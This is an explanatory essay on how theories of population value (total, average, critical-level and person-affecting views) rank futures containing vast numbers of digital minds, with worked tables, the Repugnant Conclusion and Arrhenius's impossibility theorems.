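# How theories of population value rank futures with vast numbers of digital minds

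## Digital minds and theories that rank populations

A population axiology is a theory that ranks outcomes as better or worse when those outcomes differ in who exists, how many exist and how well off they are. Philosophers built these theories around human questions, such as how many children to have or how much to spend on preventing climate change. Digital minds, which run on computer hardware, raise the same questions on a far larger scale. If such minds are possible, and if their lives can go well or badly for them, a future civilisation could contain many more of them than all the humans who have ever lived. Some leading axiologies rank that future far above a flourishing human world, some rank it about equal, and others rank it lower.

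### Welfare levels and the neutral life

A welfare level is a number that represents how good a whole life is for the one who lives it, not how happy they feel at a given moment. A life at zero is neutral, and a life above zero is worth living. *Population Ethics* (Chappell, Meissner and MacAskill, 2023) describes two ways a life could be neutral. It might contain nothing good or bad for the person, or its goods and bads might balance exactly.

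We can't measure a person's welfare level directly, so the numbers are an idealisation, but they need some structure before arithmetic on them means anything. Greaves (2017) explains in *Population axiology* that the usual assumption is a scale on which the sizes of differences are meaningful, so that the step from 10 to 30 is twice the step from 50 to 60. Celsius is such a scale. Adding up welfare across populations of different sizes also requires a non-arbitrary zero, which Celsius lacks. For example, a hundred people at level 10 have a larger total than two hundred people at level 4 (1,000 against 800), but adding 5 to every level reverses the order (1,500 against 1,800).

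Philosophers disagree about exactly where the zero lies. The literature contains several definitions of a neutral life, and the right test may depend on one's theory of welfare, as *Population Ethics and Conflict-of-Value Imprecision* points out. For example, the test might be whether pleasure balances pain if welfare is pleasure, or whether satisfied desires balance frustrated ones if welfare is getting what one wants. When judging human lives, people can at least use their own as a rough guide, but they have no such guide for digital minds.

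### Four ways to rank populations

In this literature, an outcome is a whole history of the world, and its population is everyone who ever lives in it. When two outcomes contain the same number of people, the one with the larger total welfare also has the higher average, so ranking them by total or by average gives the same result. When the numbers differ, the outcome with the larger total can have the lower average, so agreement about same-number cases does not determine how to rank these outcomes.

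In the table, N is the number of lives in an outcome, Q is their average welfare, and α is a fixed critical level, normally above zero. N* is the number of people who exist under every available option, and Q* is their average welfare in the outcome being evaluated.

| Theory | Ranking | Value of an outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Total view | The best outcome has the largest sum of welfare. | N × Q |
| Average view | The best outcome has the highest welfare per life, counting every life ever lived. | Q |
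| Critical-level view | Each life adds its welfare minus the critical level, so a life below that level makes the outcome worse. | N × (Q − α) |
| Person-affecting view | Creating a happy being is not, in itself, an improvement. | N* × Q* (necessitarian version) |

The last row of the table covers a family of theories, but a formula can represent only one of them. The table uses necessitarianism, which counts only those who will exist whichever option people choose. A common motivation for these theories is the principle that one outcome cannot be worse than another if it would be worse for no one. The British philosopher Derek Parfit discussed this principle in an essay he left unfinished in 2017.

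An example from Chappell and colleagues illustrates the formulas. One world has 100 people at wellbeing level 10, and another has 200 people at level 5. The total view gives each world 1,000 and ranks them equal. The average view gives 10 and 5. With a critical level of 2, the critical-level view gives 800 and 600. Necessitarianism also depends on who the people are. If the 100 people in the first world also live in the second, at level 5, only they count, and the values are 1,000 and 500.

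A theory can rank one outcome above another without requiring anyone to bring about the better one. Suppose a couple could have a child who would be happy and whose existence would leave everyone else's welfare unchanged. On the total view, the child's life makes the outcome better. It doesn't follow that the couple ought to have the child, because in most moral theories duties depend on more than the ranking. Greaves mentions constraints, which forbid certain means even to a better outcome, and prerogatives, which leave people some room to pursue their own projects. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, philosophers then at Oxford, apply the point to digital minds in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2020). They observe that many theories built on duties and rights treat giving one's own wealth to whoever would benefit most as admirable but optional, and taking other people's wealth for that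 purpose as wrong.

The ranking still matters to people who accept such limits. Greaves argues that the limits cannot plausibly be so severe that the overall goodness of outcomes is irrelevant to ethics, though she notes that a few philosophers disagree. The formulas also assume that the outcomes do not differ in things other than welfare that might have value of their own, such as desert or a shared culture.

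### Why the problem looked remote

The modern debate dates from Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), which examined the principle that the best outcome contains the greatest quantity of whatever makes life worth living. This principle implies the Repugnant Conclusion, that for any population of excellent lives, some larger population of lives barely worth living is better (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *The Repugnant Conclusion*). The Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick had partly anticipated this. He held that population should grow until total happiness peaks, even if average happiness peaks at a different size.

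Parfit (2004), in *Overpopulation and the Quality of Life*, a reprint of a 1986 essay, compares two outcomes for a crowded Earth, one with twice as many people as the other. Everyone in the larger population is worse off because of poor housing, overcrowded schools, pollution and a smaller share of resources. That choice is recognisable, but the extreme version, with an immense population of barely good lives, is much harder to connect with anything a government might decide. Schmidt (2020), in *Resources and the acceptability of the Repugnant Conclusion*, argues that the immense population would need many more resources than the small, happy one, so the two worlds are not alternative uses of the same planet. The human population also grows slowly, by about 1% a year according to Saad and Caviola (2024) in *Digital Minds Takeoff Scenarios*, and at that rate it takes about seventy years to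 double.

Another reason for practical people to leave population ethics alone was that its theories might all recommend the same policy. *Does Climate Change Policy Depend Importantly on Population Ethics* explores this possibility for climate change. If the theories agree there, the puzzles are irrelevant to climate policy, though just as hard in theory. Agreement on climate policy would not show that the theories also agree about digital minds, because the facts about humans that made the extreme cases unachievable may not apply to digital minds.

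### Three limits that software may lift

Biology limits how many lives a civilisation can make, how good those lives can be, and how alike they are.

A human takes nine months to produce and almost two decades to raise, whereas a digital mind could be reproduced by copying a file, provided there is hardware to run the copy. Shulman and Bostrom reason that manufacturers can keep building hardware for as long as its output pays for it, so population growth that would take humans centuries could happen within a fraction of one lifetime. Digital minds may also need less energy. In their illustration, the energy that sustains one human for a month sustains ten digital minds for a year, which is 120 times as much life from the same supply. And since chips switch millions of times faster than neurons fire, a digital mind might live through thousands of subjective years in one calendar year, although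 extra speed requires extra hardware. But in *Digital Minds*, Mogensen, Saad and Butlin say that a population explosion depends on someone having a reason to build conscious systems, and they think it possible that such systems will have little commercial value and remain curiosities.

Natural selection limits the quality of human experience because it favoured pleasures and pains that helped our ancestors reproduce, whether or not those feelings made them happy. The pleasure of eating depends on hunger, and boredom and tolerance weaken most other pleasures. Shulman and Bostrom add that evolution may have produced pains that are stronger, second for second, than any pleasure, because a few moments in a fire can deprive an animal of all its future offspring, while no single meal matters that much. An engineered mind need not inherit this imbalance. Engineered minds could also avoid the limit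 if welfare consists in getting what one wants rather than in pleasure, because a designer could give them wants that are trivially easy to satisfy. One of Shulman and Bostrom's examples is a preference that at least fourteen stars exist, though some philosophers would refuse to count so odd a preference.

Shulman and Bostrom use the term "super-beneficiaries" for beings that turn resources into welfare far more efficiently than humans do. Most of the 67 researchers and forecasters surveyed in Caviola and Saad's *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) doubted that minds with more than a thousand times the human capacity for welfare would contribute much to the total within ten years of the first digital mind. Designers could also create digital minds capable of misery outside the human range.

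Software can be copied exactly, whereas even identical twins lead different lives. Parfit gave everyone in each of his populations the same quality of life to avoid irrelevant complications, but this could be close to literally true of a million copies of one mind running in identical conditions. Copying also makes the number of lives hard to determine. Shulman and Bostrom leave open whether an exact copy is a new person or another instance of the old one. Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, describes one model on one cluster of chips that provides conversation for a hundred different virtual friends, which might be one mind or a hundred. Shiller counts each friend separately, as users encounter them, which is a reasonable convention for a forecast but doesn't settle how many lives an axiology should count.

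Estimates of the eventual scale are enormous and uncertain. In the best-known, Bostrom calculated in 2013 that the reachable universe could support at least 10^32 human lives of a century each, or 10^52 if the lives were simulated on computers. These are estimates of what physics might permit, not forecasts, and Birnbaum (2026), in *Laying Some Cause-Prioritization Groundwork for Digital Minds*, considers the argument that such populations will actually exist underdeveloped. Caviola and Saad asked respondents about the nearer term. Supposing that the first digital mind is a machine-learning system built by 2040, respondents estimated how long it would then take for digital minds' collective welfare capacity, meaning how much they could benefit or suffer in all, to match that of various numbers of humans. The median answers were one year for a thousand humans, two for a million, five for a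 billion and ten for a trillion. A minority expected far slower growth, so the mean for a trillion is nearly 500 years even without the people who answered "never", and the sample probably leans towards those who take digital minds seriously. Shiller's forecast is lower and counts AI systems with observable traits such as stable goals and a coherent personality, whether or not they are conscious. It allows for hundreds of millions by the early 2030s and billions by 2050, while Shiller's abstract gives hundreds of millions for 2050; either way the uncertainty spans several orders of magnitude. The lower figures would leave digital minds a minority beside some eight billion people, whereas a welfare capacity equal to that of a trillion humans would be more than a hundred times humanity's.

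### Adding digital minds and replacing humans

Everything from here on assumes that digital minds have welfare and that it can be measured on the same scale as human welfare, with the same zero and unit. Both assumptions could be false. Mogensen and colleagues acknowledge that some theories of consciousness rule out digital minds, but they consider the question too uncertain to dismiss the possibility. The median respondent in Caviola and Saad's survey put the chance that digital minds are possible in principle at 90%, though some respondents questioned whether anyone can compare human and machine welfare even roughly. Without a common unit, a sum or average of welfare over a mixed population is meaningless, and three of the four formulas cannot be applied to it. Nothing here assumes that digital lives are good, and Caviola and Saad found no consensus on whether digital welfare would be positive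 or negative on balance.

The question of whether it would be better to add digital minds, leaving every human life unchanged, is easily confused with the question of whether it would be better to replace humans with them. Suppose there are n humans with average welfare h and m digital minds with average welfare q. On the total view, adding the digital minds changes the value of the outcome by m × q, while replacing the humans with them changes it by (m × q) − (n × h). If the digital total is positive but smaller than the human total, adding the digital minds makes the outcome better, but replacing the humans makes it worse. An argument that the extra minds would be good to have therefore does not by itself justify giving up the humans.

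Replacement need not involve killing anyone. *The importance of getting digital consciousness right* raises the prospect of a gradual shift from human to digital populations, as a way to increase the number of minds on Earth without eradicating nature. People could live out their lives and have fewer children. The total view ranks this gradual shift and an abrupt takeover equally if they produce the same total welfare. On a person-affecting view, it matters a great deal whether the humans who lose out are already alive or would never be born.

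In practice, adding digital minds might leave existing humans worse off. Shulman and Bostrom cite the philosopher Nicholas Agar's argument that humans have a reason to oppose creating beings with a greater potential for well-being, because such beings would have the stronger claim on scarce resources once they existed. Their own example is a basic income paid equally to humans and to digital minds that copy themselves quickly. As the number of recipients grows, the payment falls towards what a digital mind needs to keep running, and eventually becomes too small for a human to live on. A very unequal division could still leave humans comfortable. Shulman and Bostrom consider a policy that gives super-beneficiaries 99.99% of all resources and humans 0.01%, and suggest that in an economy made vastly richer by digital minds, most people might find the human share nearly as good as having everything.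 They think it is easier to describe such a future than to find an arrangement that keeps the human share safe once humans are a tiny minority.

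## Four futures and the four rankings they receive

Suppose that ten billion people can either live at welfare level 50 or use some of their resources to build digital minds. In the Human-only future, they build none. In the other three futures, they build 10^15 digital minds, a hundred thousand for every human, which lowers each person's welfare to 49. These three futures differ in how well the digital minds live, which depends on their design. In the Low future, each digital mind has a life barely worth living, at level 1. In the Middling future, each lives at 30, worse off than the humans but well above neutral. In the High future, each lives at 100. The same ten billion people exist in all four futures, and the critical level is 10 throughout.

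The numbers are illustrative, but 10^15 is small beside Bostrom's estimate of 10^52 simulated lives. A thousand successive generations of a trillion digital minds would add up to 10^15. A calculation in the responses to Caviola and Saad's survey found that a trillion digital minds would need about 10^27 computing operations per second, if each needed as much computation as a human brain. That much might be available by the time the first digital mind exists, if gains in software efficiency are counted along with gains in hardware. The example leaves out everyone else who has ever lived. Including them could change the average view's ranking, but not the other three.

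### The sums

In the High future, the humans contribute 10^10 × 49 = 4.9 × 10^11 to the total and the digital minds contribute 10^15 × 100 = 10^17, which makes about 1.000005 × 10^17. Dividing this by the 1.00001 × 10^15 lives gives an average of 99.9995. On the critical-level view, each human adds 39 and each digital mind adds 90, for a sum of about 9.00004 × 10^16. On the necessitarian view, only the humans count, so the value is 4.9 × 10^11. The same steps give the rest of the table, where each theory's ranking is in brackets.

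| Future | Human welfare | Digital welfare | Total | Average | Critical-level | Necessitarian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-only | 50 | no digital minds | 5 × 10^11 (4th) | 50 (2nd) | 4 × 10^11 (3rd) | 5 × 10^11 (1st) |
| Low | 49 | 1 | 1.0005 × 10^15 (3rd) | 1.0005 (4th) | −8.9996 × 10^15 (4th) | 4.9 × 10^11 (tied 2nd) |
| Middling | 49 | 30 | 3.00005 × 10^16 (2nd) | 30.0002 (3rd) | 2.00004 × 10^16 (2nd) | 4.9 × 10^11 (tied 2nd) |
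| High | 49 | 100 | 1.000005 × 10^17 (1st) | 99.9995 (1st) | 9.00004 × 10^16 (1st) | 4.9 × 10^11 (tied 2nd) |

No two theories give the same ranking. The total, average and critical-level views all rank High above Middling and Middling above Low, because those three futures contain the same number of lives. These views differ only in where they place the Human-only future, which is last on the total view, third on the critical-level view and second on the average view.

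Necessitarianism produces a three-way tie because the digital minds exist only if people choose to build them, so their welfare does not affect the ranking, whether it is 1 or 100. The tie depends on which options are available. Greaves criticises necessitarianism for this dependence, using a case in which removing one option changes how the remaining two compare. If the Human-only future were no longer possible, and the same digital minds would exist in each of the other three, those minds would exist whatever anyone chose. Their welfare would then count, and the ranking would be High, Middling, Low.

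All four formulas also ignore how welfare is distributed. Taking one point from each of ten billion people changes every number in the table by the same amount as taking all fifty points from each of 200 million people. Many people would think the second loss much worse. Greaves and Ord (2017), in *Moral Uncertainty About Population Axiology*, point out that these theories can be modified to give priority to the worse off by replacing the ordinary average with a different kind of mean.

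### When an addition is an improvement

The rankings follow from a simple rule, which is easiest to see if we leave out the harm to humans. Suppose there are n people with average welfare h, and someone adds m digital minds at welfare w without affecting anybody else. The new average is (n × h + m × w) / (n + m), so the average changes by m × (w − h) / (n + m). The other changes follow directly from the formulas.

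| Theory | Change in value | The addition is an improvement if |
|---|---|---|
| Total view | m × w | w is above 0 |
| Critical-level view | m × (w − α) | w is above the critical level α |
| Average view | m × (w − h) / (n + m) | w is above the existing average h |
| Necessitarian view | 0 | never |

On critical-level views, adding a life at the critical level leaves the new population exactly as good as the original, as *Critical Levels, Critical Ranges, and Imprecise Exchange Rates in Population Axiology* states.

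The loss to humans raises the thresholds slightly. If each of the n humans loses c points, the m digital minds must make up n × c in total, or n × c / m each. In the example this is 10^10 × 1 / 10^15, or 0.00001. The threshold therefore rises from 0 to 0.00001 on the total view, from 10 to 10.00001 on the critical-level view, and from 50 to 50.00001 on the average view. On the necessitarian view, the value falls by n × c however well the digital minds live.

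The adjustment is tiny only because the digital minds vastly outnumber the humans. On Shiller's forecasts for the coming decades, they would not. If ten billion people each gave up a point of welfare to create only one billion digital minds, every threshold would rise by 10, to 10, 20 and 60. With a hundred million digital minds, every threshold would rise by 100. Creating minds at level 100 would then make the outcome neither better nor worse on the total view, and worse on the other three. So the welfare humans give up could decide the ranking in the near term even if it is negligible in the long run.

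For populations as large as 10^15, the three theories with thresholds together divide the possible welfare levels into four bands, and the cost hardly moves the boundaries between them.

| Welfare of each added mind | Total view | Critical-level view | Average view | Future in this band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0 | Worse | Worse | Worse | None |
| Between 0 and 10 | Better | Worse | Worse | Low |
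| Between 10 and 50 | Better | Better | Worse | Middling |
| Above 50 | Better | Better | Better | High |

The total and critical-level views rank the futures differently when w is between 0 and 10, the critical-level and average views when it is between 10 and 50, and the total and average views when it is between 0 and 50. If building the digital minds makes the humans any worse off, necessitarianism ranks the Human-only future higher at every value of w. Its ranking then differs from that of the total view when w is above 0, the critical-level view when w is above 10, and the average view when w is above 50.

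When the digital minds' welfare is below 0, all four theories rank the Human-only future higher, but necessitarianism does so only because building the minds leaves humans one point worse off. If humans lost nothing, it would rank the two futures equally, even though one contains a quadrillion miserable minds. Person-affecting views that include the asymmetry avoid this result because they count miserable lives against an outcome.

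The bands depend on the critical level, which a theory's defenders choose, and on the existing average, which is a fact about the population. The average view is the more demanding of the two here only because the humans are well off. If they lived at 5 instead of 50, the threshold under the average view would be 5, and adding minds at level 7 would be an improvement under that view but not under the critical-level view.

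### The High future does not divide the impersonal theories

The High future, with its vast digital population, comes first on the total, average and critical-level views alike. At these values, favouring such a population doesn't require the total view, even though the average view gives no weight to numbers as such and a positive critical level is meant to block the Repugnant Conclusion. The average and critical-level views differ from the total view on lives that are positive but not good enough by their standards, and lives at level 100 are good enough on both.

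A person who objects to the High future therefore needs some other reason. They could doubt that digital minds would have a welfare level of 100, or care about things other than welfare, such as the survival of human culture. Or they could hold a person-affecting view, the only kind of theory in the table that ranks the High future below the Human-only one.

The necessitarian objection depends entirely on the one point that each human gives up. If digital workers made the economy so productive that humans ended up at 51, necessitarianism would rank all three digital futures, including Low, joint first and the Human-only future last. If humans stayed at exactly 50, all four futures would tie. With a digital population this large, neither change would alter the other three rankings.

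Greaves and Ord analyse a choice with the same structure, in which people accept somewhat worse lives to settle other planets. The settlers are extra people with positive welfare, and life on Earth afterwards is the same either way. On a necessitarian view, settlement makes the outcome worse, because only the loss to the people who accept worse lives counts. On the total view, it is likely to make the outcome better, since even modest settlements would add more welfare than those people give up. On the average view, the answer depends on how well the settlers would live, which nobody knows in advance. Likewise, someone who accepts the average view cannot rank a digital future against the Human-only one without knowing whether it would be more like Middling or High.

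### How much is at stake

A ranking gives the order of the futures but not the size of the gaps between them. The High future beats the Human-only future by almost 10^17 on the total view and by almost 50 on the average view. That difference does not by itself mean that the choice matters more on the total view. Greaves and Ord give an example in which the average view assigns two populations the values 50 and 25, and note that 50 million and 25 million would represent the same theory equally well. Multiplying all of a theory's values by a million changes neither its rankings nor the ratios between its gaps. Comparing gaps across theories requires a common scale, and philosophers disagree about whether one exists.

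Even without a common scale, one can compare how each gap changes as the number of digital minds grows. With ten billion digital minds at level 100, one for each human, the average is 74.5. With a trillion it is about 99.5, and with 10^15 it is about 99.9995. The average always stays below 100, so the gain over the Human-only future stays below 50, and the first trillion minds provide about 99% of that limit. On the total view, each additional digital mind adds 100 to the gap, without limit. On the necessitarian view, the gap stays at 10^10, one point for each human, however many digital minds there are.

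The average can rise by at most 50 here because the digital minds are at level 100 and the average without them is 50. Digital minds at level 1,000 could raise it by nearly 950. On the average view, the stakes are large only if the added lives are very good, and adding more lives of the same quality soon makes little difference.

On the critical-level view, as on the total view, the stakes grow with the number of minds, but more minds can also make a future worse. Each mind in the High future adds 90, and each mind in the Low future subtracts 9. The Low future is therefore 9 × 10^15 worse than the Human-only future on the critical-level view, but 10^15 better on the total view. Greaves and Ord observe that if the additional lives are mediocre, the case against a large population on a critical-level view can become as overwhelming as the case for one usually is on the total view.

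Whether the stakes are limited can change which option ranks first. In *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, Tarsney and Thomas (2024) imagine ten billion existing people at welfare 1. One option raises them all to 2, and another leaves them at 1 and creates new people at 1.5. On the total view, the second option is better if it creates more than about 6.7 billion people. On the average view, creating new people is better than doing nothing, but raising the existing people to 2 is better still, however many are created, because the average with new people always stays below 1.5. In the four-futures example, if the humans could use their resources to raise their own welfare from 50 to 101, the average view would rank that above the High future, whether the High future contained 10^15 digital minds or 10^52. On the total view, the High future would be better by a factor of about 100,000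 even with only 10^15 digital minds.

The stakes can also be expressed as the chance of success that would make a gamble worth taking. This requires no common scale, because each calculation uses only one theory's values. Suppose people can either have the Human-only future for certain or take a gamble that leads to the High future or to a world in which the same ten billion people live neutral lives and nobody builds anything. Suppose also that they choose the option with the higher expected value. On the average view, the gamble is worth taking only if the chance of the High future is more than about one in two. On the total view, about one in 200,000 is enough, and on the critical-level view, about one in 180,000. On the necessitarian view, no chance is high enough, because the High future is slightly worse than the Human-only future.

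The Human-only future has about 0.0005% of the value of the High one on the total view, and half its value on the average view. *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, a summary of the paper *No Easy Eutopia*, concludes more generally that on the total view, a small population of excellent lives could miss out on almost all the possible value.

If the digital population were a thousand times larger, the required chance of winning would stay at about one in two on the average view but fall to about one in 200 million on the total view. Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026) calls this pattern "extreme fanaticism" and treats it as a serious objection to the total view. On that view, however good the guaranteed outcome is and however terrible losing would be, a large enough prize makes the gamble better, even with a tiny chance of winning.

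## The total view and very large numbers of barely good lives

On the total view, the Low future is far better than the Human-only one, because its total is about 2,000 times as large. The humans supply only about 0.05% of that total. Without them, the Low future would contain only the 10^15 digital minds at level 1, and the total view would still rank it far above ten billion people at level 50. That ranking is an instance of the Repugnant Conclusion if level 50 counts as an excellent life.

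On the total view, enough digital minds with barely good lives outweigh a human population, however excellent the humans' lives are. A population of 10^15 digital minds at welfare level 1 outweighs ten billion humans at any level below 100,000. If the humans lived at level one million, it would take slightly more than 10^16 digital minds to outweigh them.

If the humans live at level 50, far fewer digital minds are needed. Slightly more than 500 billion at level 1 would make up for losing all the humans. Schmidt's objection, that the immense population would need far more resources than the small one, is weaker here. On Shulman and Bostrom's illustrative figures, the power that sustains ten billion humans could sustain 1.2 trillion digital minds, more than twice the number required. If those figures are roughly right, the choice in the Repugnant Conclusion could be between two uses of the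 same power supply.

### What a barely good digital life might be like

Very different lives can have a welfare level of 1. One digital mind might be mildly content for decades and never experience anything better. If welfare builds up evenly over time, another might have experiences as good as those of a human at level 50 but run for only a fiftieth as long, or about nineteen months if the human lives for eighty years. A third might have joys worth 1,000 and pains worth 999. The total view treats these lives as equally valuable, but its conclusion about very large numbers of them is harder to accept for some kinds of life than for others.

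The total view's ranking of the Low future above the Human-only future is easiest to accept when the lives in the Low future are short. In that version, every moment is as good as an ordinary moment in the Human-only future, and there are about 2,000 times as many moments. A critic would have to say that joining good moments into long lives has some value that the welfare levels don't include.

How readers judge dull lives depends a lot on what they imagine. Parfit imagined a life of "muzak and potatoes", and *Population Ethics* mentions an argument that such a life would not be worth living. Knutsson (2024), in an essay on the state of the field, observes that when authors describe lives of low positive welfare, the people in them tend to suffer or have disorders, and that even a bare description suggests boredom and dissatisfaction. A human who had only muzak and potatoes would be bored,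 but a digital mind might be built without the capacity for boredom. Imagining such a mind is therefore a cleaner test of whether mild, steady pleasure is enough to make a life worth living.

Parfit himself suggested that no quantity of muzak and potatoes can make up for losing the best things in life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes these things disappearing one at a time on the way from the excellent population to the enormous one: first Mozart, then Haydn, then Venice. This "superiority" view blocks the conclusion that the enormous population is better if its minds are dull, but not if they are short-lived, because short-lived minds could listen to Mozart for nineteen months. The view also has an awkward consequence for a long series of kinds of day, from wonderful to drab, in which each kind is worse than the last by no more than a pinprick. If some number of wonderful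 days is better than any number of drab ones, then somewhere in the series some number of one kind of day must be better than any number of the next kind, although the two hardly differ.

The conclusion is hardest to accept when great pains nearly cancel great joys. The Low future would then contain almost 10^18 points of pain, and calling it good means accepting that each mind's joys compensate for its own suffering. If the pains turned out 0.2% worse than the designers estimated, each life would fall from 1 to about −1, and the digital minds would subtract about 10^15 from the total instead of adding it. A short, happy life would still be happy after an error of the same size. Since nobody knows how to measure digital welfare that precisely, even supporters of the total view have reason to avoid building such minds.

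### The Mere Addition Paradox

Rejecting the total view does not remove the problem, because Parfit found that weaker premises lead to the same conclusion. The table shows two rounds of his argument, starting with ten people who live at level 50.

| Population | Who is in it | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 people at 50 | 500 | 50 |
| A+ | 10 people at 50 and 10 at 25 | 750 | 37.5 |
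| B | 20 people at 40 | 800 | 40 |
| B+ | 20 people at 40 and 20 at 20 | 1,200 | 30 |
| C | 40 people at 32 | 1,280 | 32 |

The move from A to A+ adds ten people whose lives are well worth living and changes nothing for the original ten. This does not seem to make the outcome worse. The move from A+ to B keeps the same twenty people. Ten of them lose 10 points and the other ten gain 15, so the total and the average both rise, and everyone ends up equally well off. B therefore seems better than A+. If A+ is at least as good as A, and B is better than A+, then B is better than A.

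Each further round doubles the population and cuts everyone's welfare by a fifth. After eighteen rounds there are about 2.6 million people at level 0.9, and by the same reasoning this population is better than the original ten people. If the sequence started with the ten billion people of the Human-only future, it would end with about 2.6 × 10^15 lives at level 0.9, roughly the scale of the Low future.

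Parfit saw a gap in this argument. Perhaps A+ is neither worse than A, better, nor equally good, because the two cannot be ranked precisely. In that case, it does not follow that B is better than A. Huemer (2008), in *In Defence of Repugnance*, closes the gap by letting the original people gain as well. One million people live at level 100. In the next world, the same million live at 101, and another 99 million people live at level 1. In the last world, all 100 million live at 3. This takes a single round, and each move looks like an improvement. Huemer defends the first move by arguing that everyone who would exist in either world has a self-interested reason to prefer the larger one, because the original people gain a point and the others get a life worth living. Some philosophers doubt that the interests of people who exist in only one of the worlds should count, but even without those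 interests there is a reason to prefer the larger world, since the people who exist in both are better off in it.

The average and critical-level views reject this first move. The average falls from 100 to 2, and with a critical level of 10, the new lives subtract 891 million. Defenders of these views must say that a change can make the world worse even though it benefits the original people and adds only lives worth living. Another option is to deny that "better than" is transitive, as the philosophers Larry Temkin and Stuart Rachels do. Huemer gives the familiar reply that someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay a small sum for each swap and end up with their original option and less money. A third option is to hold that further lives of much the same kind add less and less value, as on Forethought's saturation view.

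Other arguments for the Repugnant Conclusion start from what is good for a single person. Francis (2023), in *Intrapersonal Arguments for the Repugnant Conclusion*, shows that a version of it follows from very minimal principles of prudence and Pareto principles, which roughly require that what is better for everyone is better overall.

With digital minds, people could carry out something like Huemer's sequence. A company might create digital workers whose lives are barely good and whose labour makes every human slightly richer. Later, the workers, who vastly outnumber the humans, might receive an equal share of resources, which could raise total welfare, average welfare and equality. Shulman and Bostrom's basic-income example is similar. Anyone who objects to the final outcome has to object either to a step that benefited everybody or to a fairer division that also increased welfare.

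### Arrhenius's impossibility theorems

The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius turned paradoxes of this kind into proofs that no theory can satisfy every condition that seems reasonable. *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies* (Arrhenius 2000) shows that any theory that ranks outcomes by welfare alone and meets three reasonable conditions must imply at least one of three counterintuitive conclusions. *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics* (Arrhenius 2011) uses weaker conditions, which makes its theorem harder to reject. It proves that no population axiology satisfies all five of the following conditions.

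| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Egalitarian Dominance | A perfectly equal population is better than another of the same size if everyone in it is better off than everyone in the other. |
| General Non-Extreme Priority | Raising enough people from barely good lives to excellent ones is at least as good as making one person slightly better off, however badly off that person is. |
| Non-Elitism | It is at least as good to lower one person's welfare slightly, if this brings enough worse-off people up to that person's new level. |
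| Weak Non-Sadism | There is some number of lives at some negative level such that adding any number of good lives is at least as good as adding those bad ones. |
| Weak Quality Addition | Whoever else exists, there is some number of excellent lives, and some number of terrible ones, such that adding the excellent lives is at least as good as adding the terrible lives plus any number of barely good ones. |

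All five conditions are modest. Weak Non-Sadism, for example, allows that adding one slightly bad life could be better than adding a million good ones, as long as adding some larger or more miserable group would not be.

The proof works by repeating small trades. Non-Elitism allows one person to drop from 50 to 49 if enough people at level 1 rise to 49. Repeating this for more people and through more steps allows any number of people to fall from 50 to 2, provided that enough others rise from 1 to 2. The levelling moves in the Mere Addition Paradox rely on trades like this. Repeating General Non-Extreme Priority also produces larger trades, and together the enlarged trades contradict the remaining conditions.

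This method requires that a finite number of small steps connects any two welfare levels. Arrhenius considers the requirement harmless because, even if there were infinitely many levels between 1 and 50, one could pick a finite, finely spaced selection of them. Someone who holds the superiority view can still deny that small steps lead all the way from an excellent life to muzak and potatoes, but then has to accept the sharp break between two nearly identical kinds of day.

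The total view satisfies the first four conditions and violates Weak Quality Addition. The average view and positive critical-level views violate Weak Non-Sadism, so they imply a version of the Sadistic Conclusion, which says that adding miserable lives can be better than adding good ones. The theorem shows that every theory of population value must violate at least one of the conditions, so it isn't an objection to the total view in particular. People still have to judge which violation is the most acceptable.

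### Extreme suffering and cheap copies

Besides the Repugnant Conclusion, the total view implies what Arrhenius calls the Very Repugnant Conclusion, which makes the view harder to accept. For any population of excellent lives and any number of lives of terrible suffering, the total view ranks a population of those suffering lives plus enough barely good ones above the population of excellent lives.

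Suppose that the Low future also contains a trillion digital minds at level −100, a hundred for every human. They lower the total by 10^14, to about 9 × 10^14. This is still about 1,800 times the total of the Human-only future, in which nobody has a life below zero. A thousand times as many suffering minds would make the total negative, but having about 100 times as many barely good minds as well would again make the future better than the Human-only one.

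Arrhenius notes that a person could accept the Repugnant Conclusion and reject the Very Repugnant Conclusion by giving suffering more weight than happiness. But a fixed extra weight is not enough to avoid the second conclusion. If each point of a life below zero counts ten times as much, the trillion suffering minds subtract 10^15 from the total, and the Low future ranks just below the Human-only one. Adding slightly more than ten billion minds at level 1, an increase of 0.001%, would make the Low future rank higher again. To block the Very Repugnant Conclusion, a theory has to imply either that no number of barely good lives can make up for such suffering or that the value barely good lives can add is limited.

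Copying makes this a practical worry. It takes 101 minds at level 1 to outweigh one mind at −100. For humans, that would mean 101 births and lifetimes of food and housing, but software needs only copies and hardware. A company whose products suffer could run enough contented copies to outweigh the suffering and describe it as offset, much as airlines do with carbon emissions. On the total view, running both groups would be better than running neither, but running only the contented copies would be better still. The offset argument therefore works only if the company can't run the contented copies without the suffering minds, for instance because the suffering minds earn the money that pays for the copies.

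Copying can also multiply mistakes. If a design that seems to produce lives at level 1 produces lives at −100 under certain conditions, everyone who runs it under those conditions repeats the error. People could then unintentionally create a trillion miserable minds.

### Whether intuitions about huge numbers are reliable

Defenders of the total view often accept the Repugnant Conclusion and argue that the sense of repugnance is misleading. Huemer gives several reasons to distrust it. Beyond a certain size, large numbers feel much the same, so people give an enormous population no more weight than a merely big one. People also tend to ask which world they would rather live in, which ignores how many others get to live. They underestimate how small amounts add up, and they may mistake barely good lives for bad ones.

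These explanations are plausible, but the intuition does not depend only on large numbers. Sakamoto (2024), in *How to Avoid Both the Repugnant and Sadistic Conclusions*, compares ten people at level 10, a decent quality of life, with 101 people at level 1, who barely survive in poverty. The larger group has the higher total, by 101 to 100. Anyone can picture a hundred people, and many would still choose the ten. Perhaps they are imagining poverty as worse than level 1. Huemer's last explanation would then apply, but not the one about large numbers.

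The point about large numbers also does not favour the total view in the Very Repugnant case, because a trillion lives of torment are as hard to imagine as a quadrillion lives of mild contentment. If people fail to appreciate how much good the contented lives add up to, they probably also fail to appreciate how much suffering the other lives contain.

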